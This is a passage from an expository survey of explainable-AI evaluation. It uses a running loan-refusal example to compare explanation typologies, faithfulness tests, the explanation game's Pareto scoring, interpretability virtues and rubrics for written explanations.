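In the school pilot, Bob and Mary apply for a place for their son Chris. Their first choice, Bassett Green Primary, turns him down, and their second choice accepts him. England's School Admissions Code requires the authorities to give parents the reason for a refusal, along with the deadline and contact details for an appeal. The sample letter explains that the school gives priority to five groups of children, such as those in care and those with a sibling at the school. Chris qualified only for the last group, which is based on distance from the school. He ranked 33rd in that group, and the school had room for 18. The admissions team also decided to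 tell parents that if they accept the place at the second school, their child stays on the waiting list for the first. No rule required this explanation, so it counts as recommended, not mandatory.

This is a much better explanation than "the school is full", but its numbers don't add up. The letter lists 175 places but 185 admissions under the five criteria (15, 17, 30, 105 and 18). Some children might be counted under two criteria, but the letter doesn't mention this. The loan pilot is also inconsistent, describing the same record as a "late payment" in Alex's letter and a "missed payment" in the version for staff. These are only samples, so nobody lost a loan or a school place, but parents and borrowers would want to dispute such details.

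The nine dimensions don't prevent mistakes like these. The goal called accuracy concerns the data that goes into the system, not the explanation that comes out. If the letter to Ana gave her street as the reason instead of her debt, every entry in the table above could stay nearly the same. Tsakalakis and colleagues warn, though, that the quality of an explanation depends on how well the organisation has recorded its decision process. Yao's scheme does a little better, because a diagnostic explanation has to identify something that affected the output, so it couldn't cite Ana's street, which had no effect.

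### When a language model writes the letter

The lender might instead ask a language model to write to Ana. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a taxonomy synthesized from more than 70 surveys to explanations that a language model produces from a prompt. It drops some older categories, such as mathematical constraints on an explanation's form, because these matter less for ordinary prose. It adds the audience and the goal, because the same model can write for anyone.

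One taxonomy for designers has three parts. Under context, the designer specifies the task, the type of data, the audience and the goal. Under generation and presentation, the designer chooses the model that will write the explanation, what information it receives, whether people can ask follow-up questions, and whether the result is plain text or includes pictures or sliders. Under evaluation, the designer picks which properties to test and in what setting.

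Nejadgholi and colleagues show how a designer can turn these headings into a prompt. In their example, a drone photographs traffic, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, has to report anything unusual to the drone's operator. The prompt specifies the task, the data, the audience, the goal and the format of the answer. Given a picture of a roundabout, the model described how traffic normally moves around one, reported a bus blocking the way as an anomaly, and rated its confidence as high.

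The operator now knows why the scene is unusual but not how the model recognised it. Nejadgholi and colleagues intended this, because in their scheme an operator needs to know why the behaviour is abnormal, while a developer needs to know why the model classified it as abnormal. But they also define natural-language explanations as text that conveys how parts of the input influence a model's prediction, and the text about the bus probably doesn't do this. It explains the road, just as "large debts often lead to default" explains borrowers. A designer who fills in the goal carefully will at least know whether the model has to explain the scene or its own classification.

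On a strict reading, the taxonomy's list of audiences leaves out Ana, the person the letter is for. The first four audiences are people who build a system, operate it, act on its outputs or audit it. The fifth is the "decision subject", which Nejadgholi and colleagues describe as someone whose data went into training the model. The name seems to fit Ana, but she may never have borrowed from this lender before.

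Nejadgholi and colleagues admit that prompted explanations tend to be more plausible than faithful. They consider faithfulness necessary for every audience but leave the problem of guaranteeing it to others. The drone prompt therefore specifies the explanation's subject and audience, but it gives the operator no way to check whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Keeping the evidence for each claim

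*GFGE*, a framework from October 2026, deals with this problem more directly by separating interpreting from explaining. An analyst who works out how the lender's formula treats debt is interpreting, or "sense-reading". An analyst who selects some of those findings and puts them in a letter is explaining, or "sense-giving". Ana then has to interpret the letter, and she may take it to mean something the analyst didn't intend.

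The framework assigns every step in producing an explanation to one of five roles:

- Data interpretation establishes what the inputs mean, such as whether "debt" includes a mortgage, and which of them a person could change.
- Model interpretation reads something the model actually uses, such as the weight of −3.
- Output interpretation records what the model produced, such as Ana's score of 30.
- Post-hoc analysis covers any extra work, such as fitting a surrogate or searching for a counterfactual.
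- Aggregation selects claims and words them for a particular audience.

Each claim has a record of its source, the step that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, and its assumptions and limits. If any necessary evidence is missing, the analyst must mark the claim as unresolved.

These records show differences that ordinary labels can hide. Suppose the lender's explanations include the rule "The lender refuses people who owe more than 5". Most typologies classify this only as a rule, and a reader can't tell from the rule itself how it was produced. If an analyst found it inside a model that decides by rules, it comes from model interpretation and describes what the model does. If the analyst fitted it to the model's past decisions, it comes from post-hoc analysis and may be wrong about people like Fay, who owes 10 and gets the loan.

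For the draft letter, the designer would need separate evidence for three claims. Ana's form shows that her debt is 10, and the lender's records show that the model refused her. The claim that it refused her because of the debt needs support from the formula or from a test in which someone changed the debt. If the letter gave her street as the reason, the designer would find no such support. If a language model writes the letter, it may reword the claims on record, but somebody has to find support for any claim it adds before the letter goes out.

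Records also help with advice. The designer could trace every step of the search that produced the recommendation for Cara to earn 35 and still have no record showing that she can do so without losing her points for long employment.

But a well-documented claim can still be false. An analyst might fit a poor surrogate, record exactly how, and still pass its mistakes on to Ana. *GFGE* acknowledges that filling all the roles doesn't show that an explanation is correct or that anyone understands it. It seems best to treat the framework as a way to find untested claims.

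### Do typologies improve designs?

The two pilots come closest to a test. Tsakalakis and colleagues showed the explanations to one focus group at each partner, and all participants agreed that the explanations went further than existing practice. They thought the explanations would be easier to understand because they contained more detail about the decision or suited the recipient better.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The participants came from the teams that produce explanations and the teams that answer requests from the public, so no borrowers or parents judged the letters. The partners had also helped write the explanations they were judging. Lawyers and engineers had spent a great deal of effort on the new explanations, so the improvement over the old ones might have come from that effort, or from reading the regulator's guidance closely, rather than from the nine dimensions.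 A designer using only the list of minimum contents would also have noticed that Ana's letter lacked an address for appeals.

Tsakalakis and colleagues report a benefit more specific to the typology. Classifying the requirements helped the legal engineer find duplicates, so that one explanation could satisfy several rules. This saves the company work, which matters if it would otherwise explain nothing, but it doesn't make any single explanation better.

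The other schemes have been tested less. Yao argues for the four kinds on philosophical grounds and leaves developing measures for each to later work. Nejadgholi and colleagues plan to validate their taxonomy through experiments with specialists in human-computer interaction. For *GFGE*, a single author applied the five roles to three outside methods, with no second person to check the classifications and no user study.

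In a proper experiment, several teams could write refusal letters for the same lender, with the same time and legal guidance, but only half would have a typology. Applicants would read the letters and try to work out what would get them the loan, how to appeal, and whether the lender had used a wrong figure that the researchers had planted in their file. It would make sense to test first whether designers can apply a typology consistently, as *GFGE* proposes to do with independent coders. One designer might classify "You were refused because your debt is 10" as a diagnostic explanation and conclude that the letter still needs an explication for Ana. Another might classify it as an explication and send it without checking it against the model.

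## By what criteria can two explanations be compared?

Suppose two designers at the lender each draft a letter telling Ana why she was refused. One draft cites an income below 40, and the other cites a debt above 5. Both are short and get her figures right, so the lender needs another way to choose between them.

Cabitza and colleagues divide the possible criteria into epistemological and psychological ones. Broadly, epistemological criteria concern whether an explanation fits the model, and psychological criteria concern whether it helps a person. An engineer can test whether an explanation fits without meeting Ana, by changing the debt on her form or by counting how often a rule gives the same decision as the model. To find out whether a letter helps, someone has to ask Ana what she thinks of it, have her predict other applicants' results, or see what she does next.

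The two kinds of test can give different results. Snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, so someone who judged by plausibility would mark down LIME's explanation of the wolf classifier, even though the explanation was right that the classifier relied on snow.

### Twelve properties

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve properties of good explanations drawn from the literature. Six concern an explanation's content, three its presentation and three its user.

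| Property | Main idea | Example for Ana's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Everything in it is true of the model | It doesn't cite her street |
| Completeness | It covers as much of the model as possible | It mentions income as well as debt |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Anyone with her exact figures gets the same letter |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Someone who owes 10.1 gets almost the same letter |
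| Contrastivity | It deals with "why not?" or "what if?" | It gives an income that would have got her the loan |
| Covariate complexity | Its concepts make sense to people | It refers to "debt", not "input 2" |
| Compactness | It is short | It gives one or two reasons |
| Composition | Its format is clear | It uses sentences, not a page of weights |
| Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty | It gives the chance that the reason is wrong |
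| Context | It suits the user's needs | It mentions changes she could make |
| Coherence | It fits what people already believe | Large debts count against applicants |
| Controllability | The user can interact with it | She can try out other figures |

No explanation is likely to do well on all twelve criteria. For example, a printout of every multiplication in a network is as complete as an explanation can be, but it is also among the least compact.

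Consistency is more controversial as a criterion than it looks. For methods that observe only inputs and outputs, it requires that two models with the same outputs get the same explanations. In McDonnell's case of the rejected loan applicant, a method that met this requirement couldn't reveal whether the program checked the contract or the applicant's ethnicity first.

Nauta and colleagues also reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples as evidence, and 22% tested their method on people. Most papers that measured any of the twelve properties measured only one or two, usually coherence and a form of completeness (how well an explanation accounts for the model's outputs), neither of which shows that an explanation is correct.

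### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers usually have to test faithfulness, which Nauta and colleagues call correctness, indirectly.

Researchers can try a method on a model they already understand. If a tool attributed any of Ana's score to her street, anyone with the lender's formula could see the mistake. They can also create their own data. One team generated pictures of flowers in which only colour separated the classes, trained a model on them, and checked whether the explanations pointed to the coloured area. This test assumes that the model learned to use colour, so it's sensible to check first that it classifies the pictures almost perfectly.

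Another test is to scramble the model's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced this test, showed that heatmaps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the classifier. Passing the test proves little, since a wrong explanation can also change when the weights do.

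Researchers often test a feature attribution by deleting an input and measuring how much the output changes. Setting Ana's income to zero lowers her score by 60, and setting her debt to zero raises it by 30. Both changes match her attribution. But deleting one feature at a time fails when either of two features would be enough by itself to produce the output. In McDonnell's case, neither a longer contract alone nor a different ethnicity alone would have prevented the rejection, so by this test neither would seem to matter. Researchers can avoid the problem by deleting features cumulatively, most important first, and comparing the result with deletion in a random order.

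Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. The lender's formula can handle an income of zero, but a network might respond to it erratically. Some researchers replace the deleted value with a realistic one instead. Others delete the feature from the training data and train again, but then they are testing a different model from the one that refused Ana.

Papers sometimes present a surrogate's rate of agreement with the model as a measure of correctness. Nauta and colleagues object, citing a proof by Christopher Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, one can build another that gives the same outputs on all the data but produces arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps.

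### Does satisfaction track understanding?

The easiest psychological test is to ask people how good an explanation is. Nauta and colleagues distinguish these ratings from objective results, such as how well people perform a task. They also report a concern that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect over ones that reflect the model better.

Ratings seem to be a poor substitute for a test. In van der Waa and colleagues' insulin study, Chromik and colleagues' loan study, and Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4, people's confidence or sense of understanding did not reliably predict how well they did.

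This doesn't show that satisfaction and understanding are unrelated, because feeling confident or well informed is not quite the same as being satisfied. Someone could be satisfied with a letter because it was polite, for example. Still, a lender that asked applicants only whether they found its letters clear would have little reason to think the applicants could use the letters.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) judges explanations by how well people perform on new cases. People play a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different layout, helped by explanations generated from rules that a program has learned. By this measure, an explanation can do harm by leaving people worse at the game than they would have been without it. The paper hypothesizes that this happens when the rules are complex and hard to carry out in one's head. A satisfaction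 score could easily miss such harm, since people don't know how well they would have played without the explanation.

### The explanation game

Even with good measurements of both kinds, the lender has to combine them somehow. David Watson and Luciano Floridi, who build on Woodward's theory, describe the process as a game. Alice wants to know why a model gave a certain output. Bob, who can run the model on any input, does all he can to help her. Either of them could be a team of people and software. A round goes like this:

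1. Alice names a foil and chooses the terms in which she wants the explanation. She also lists the causes she suspects, how likely each one seems, the actions open to her and how much she values each result.
2. Bob translates the model's inputs and outputs into her terms. For an image classifier, he might replace pixels with curves and edges.
3. Bob fits a simpler model to the translated data, such as a list of rules. He can give more weight to cases like the one she asked about.
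4. Alice asks what would have happened if various things had been different. Bob answers from his simpler model until she feels able to answer such questions herself.
5. They score the explanation and can then play again, with another simple model or different terms.

The score has three parts. Accuracy is how closely Bob's model matches the original. Simplicity is how closely Alice's own predictions match Bob's model, so it depends on her as well as on the explanation. Relevance is how much she can expect to gain from her best action, given what she now believes. An explanation that made her wrongly optimistic could score well on relevance, which is a good reason to score accuracy separately.

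One explanation beats another if it is better in at least one of these respects and no worse in the others. The explanations that nothing beats form a Pareto frontier, a term from economics for a set of options in which any gain on one measure means a loss on another. Alice picks whichever explanation on the frontier suits her. She may also set minimum standards, and if nothing on the frontier meets them, she has to lower them or start again with different terms.

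Watson and Floridi argue that the players will almost surely reach the frontier under three conditions. Their models must come from families of limited complexity, every what-if question must have a single answer that the data can settle, and Alice must update her beliefs rationally. The frontier is only the best available for the terms Alice chose, and choosing those terms is the hard part. Deciding which of 50 features to include already gives 2⁵⁰ possibilities, more than a thousand trillion.

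Watson and Floridi include relevance because of cases like this one. A bank lends only to people who are white or wealthy, and it turns down a poor black woman. It tells her that her finances were the reason. This is true and simple, but so is the explanation that she was refused because of her race, which would matter far more to her if she were deciding whether to sue. Watson and Floridi note that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP don't account for the user's interests and so can't distinguish between these explanations. A third explanation, the full rule "white or wealthy", is hardly longer and is right about every applicant, whereas a rule about wealth alone is wrong about poor white applicants and a rule about race alone is wrong about rich black ones.

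### Three explanations of Ana's refusal

The lender can score its drafts in a simplified version of the game by treating each one as a rule. The first rule is to refuse people who earn less than 40 and lend to everyone else. The second is to refuse people who owe more than 5 and lend to everyone else. The third is the full formula with its cut-offs. Ines, a new applicant, earns 15, owes 2 and has been in her job for a year, so she scores 24.

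| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Lender's decision | Income rule | Debt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 10 | 1 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Ben | 30 | 3 | 1 | Loan | Refusal | Loan |
| Ana's colleague | 40 | 20 | 1 | Refusal | Loan | Refusal |
| Cara | 25 | 10 | 3 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Fay | 60 | 10 | 1 | Loan | Loan | Refusal |
| Ines | 15 | 2 | 1 | Refusal | Refusal | Loan |

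Each rule is right about four of the six applicants. Simplicity is measured by the number of variables each explanation uses. An explanation scores 1 for relevance if Ana could answer her question correctly from it and 0 if she couldn't.

| Explanation | Agreement with the lender | Variables | "What income would have got me the loan?" | "Why did Ben get the loan when I didn't?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
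| Full formula | 6 of 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Income rule | 4 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Debt rule | 4 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Ana asks about income, the income rule is better than the debt rule, because they tie on agreement and number of variables and only the income rule answers her question. If she asks about Ben, who has the same income, the debt rule is better. The formula remains a candidate in both cases because it is the most accurate, so the lender still has to decide whether two more correct decisions justify two more variables.

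The comparison also depends on the reader. An accountant might predict decisions from the formula as easily as from a one-line rule. In the original game, where simplicity depends on the listener's mistakes, all three explanations would then be equally simple. The formula would beat the income rule and the debt rule on both questions.

The choice of applicants also affects the result. Suppose the table included Gus, who earns 10 and owes 6, instead of Ines. Both rules are right about Gus, so the debt rule would be right about five people and the income rule about four. The debt rule would then not be ruled out even when Ana asks about income, although it contains no information about income.

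An explanation can also score high for agreement and still be unfaithful. The clerk's explanation is that the lender approves people whose debt is at most a quarter of their income. This is right about everyone except Ines, and it gives Ana the correct income of 40. With five correct decisions and two variables, it would be on the frontier for both questions, even though the model never computes a ratio. The lender needs a test of faithfulness to rule it out.

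### Judging accounts of a network's mechanisms

Explanations based on a model's internals can conflict, so we still need to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that studied the same network, trained on an algebraic task, and proposed contradictory mechanisms. Both accounts had seemed valid.

To choose between such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They first require that an account be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace the causal steps and make testable predictions. They then draw virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

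- Bayesian: the explanation makes the observed data probable, makes precise predictions, connects separate observations and is plausible given what we already know.
- Kuhnian, after Thomas Kuhn: it is consistent, simple and fruitful, which means that it also fits data collected later.
- Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch: it is falsifiable and hard to vary.
- Nomological, after Hempel and Oppenheim: it appeals to general laws.

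They define most of these mathematically. For example, co-explanation measures how well an account ties observations together:

log [ P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ]

Suppose an account E of the lender's network says that two units both respond to debt, so they are always on or off together, and each is on half the time. The probability that both are on is then 0.5. If the units were independent, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. E therefore scores log(0.5/0.25) = log 2 for the observation that both are on, while an account that treated the units as unrelated would score zero.

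Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity. Take the engineer's report that a unit computes 3 × debt, when in fact its output can't rise above 90. Adding "up to a maximum of 90" makes the report slightly more complex but lets it fit everyone who owes more than 30. If there are enough such people, the original report was easy to improve and so was not hard to vary. A separate exception for each of them would cost far more in complexity.

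Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. One can count the things an explanation mentions or the bits needed to write it down, or measure the length of the shortest program that would generate it. The lender's formula and a table of every possible applicant's score tied on Buijsman's measures of depth, but the formula is simpler by the number of bits because the table is enormously longer.

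How researchers measure simplicity affects which features they choose. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into "features", only a few of which are active at once. If researchers measure simplicity by the number of active features, splitting "debt" into "debt of 5 to 6", "debt of 6 to 7" and so on makes the explanation no less simple, because only one of these is active for any applicant. Counting bits discourages such splitting because it makes the list of features longer.

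Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grade four approaches: clustering inputs, sparse autoencoders, circuits (parts of a network that carry out a task) and compact proofs. They find compact proofs promising. Researchers using this approach rely on an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. A good explanation shortens the proof without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much. In 2025 nobody knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

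The grades show how much each approach emphasizes a virtue, so a method can get full marks for accuracy and still produce a wrong account of a particular network. Simplicity is also a debatable sign of truth here. Physicists may have grounds to expect simple laws, but training could produce a messy mechanism, and a true account of it would be messy too.

### A rubric for written explanations

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) adapts teachers' essay-marking rubrics to explanations by people and language models. An evaluator has to specify the task, the audience and the goal before using the rubric.

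The evaluator then works up through three types of explanation, stopping at the first failure. A commentary states an action and a reason, as in "The lender refused you because your debt is 10". A good commentary is concise, appropriate and coherent, with correct grammar, suitable words and linked sentences. A justification adds evidence, which must be plausible. An argument adds emotional appeals or qualifiers such as "probably", and must make the writer's position clear.

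Galvan-Sosa and colleagues collected about 26,000 explanations from seven people and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. Each person or model explained their answers to multiple-choice questions that tested common sense, spotting fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. Two human experts and GPT-4o evaluated 920 of the explanations, and GPT-4o alone evaluated another 4,140. The two experts' agreement, measured on the researchers' own scale, was 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.88 for the detailed checks.

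Most explanations were justifications, and few were bad. Wordiness was the fault in about 97% of the bad commentaries by open language models and 99% of those by closed ones. Language professionals more often made grammatical errors, and the other human writers more often had problems with coherence.

The order of the checks may exaggerate the role of wordiness. An explanation that repeats itself fails at the first level, so the evaluator never checks whether its evidence is plausible. Comparing wordiness with grammar or word choice is fairer, because the evaluator checks all three at the same level.

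The rubric omits faithfulness because Galvan-Sosa and colleagues wanted general criteria that didn't depend on how AI models work. They also kept explanations of wrong answers. A letter could therefore tell Ana that the lender refused her because of her street, add that most people there owe a lot, and pass as a good justification under the rubric. That is acceptable for judging writing quality, but the lender would have to check separately whether the letter was true.

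### Can one score rank explanations?

A single score would let developers compare explanation tools as they compare classifiers, or train models to produce better explanations. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, tried to set a standard with three axioms: identical cases should get identical explanations, similar cases should get similar ones, and cases from different groups should get different ones. Honegger used the axioms to compare LIME and SHAP on models that predicted house prices and machine failures.

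Anyone can check these axioms without knowing who will read the explanations. But a tool that repeated each applicant's form back to them would do well on all three without explaining anything. Schuster and Boge's tests of robustness have a similar limit. The degree of explainability also rises when a lender attaches a leaflet. Honegger concedes that interpretability depends partly on the user, since a good explanation for one person may not be understandable to another.

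Others think it makes no sense to rank explanations until somebody specifies a user. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) quotes the view that being an explanation "is not a property of the text" but depends also on the learner's knowledge, situation and goals. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of interpretability, reports that some people think a good explanation depends on the question. It suggests that an answer to a why-question is complete when one can no longer keep asking why. Ana could keep asking why for a long time, from her debt to the weight of −3 to the lender's past loans, so in practice someone has to decide which of these questions count. Yao likewise holds that different types of explanation have different criteria. For example, an engineer's diagnosis can be good even if Ana can't follow it.

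The case for fixing a question and an audience is strong, but some comparisons depend very little on either. A letter that cites Ana's debt is better than an equally clear letter that cites her street, because the second letter is false. This holds for anyone who wants to know why the model refused her, whether that is Ana, an engineer or a regulator.

The choice is harder when each explanation is better in some way, and a single score then depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Suppose the lender scores its three candidates by the share of decisions they get right, minus 0.1 for each variable. The formula gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and each rule gets about 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57, so the formula wins. If the penalty is 0.2, the formula gets 0.4 and each rule gets about 0.47, so the rules win. The model doesn't determine the right penalty, so the lender has to know who will read the explanation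 and how much algebra they can follow.
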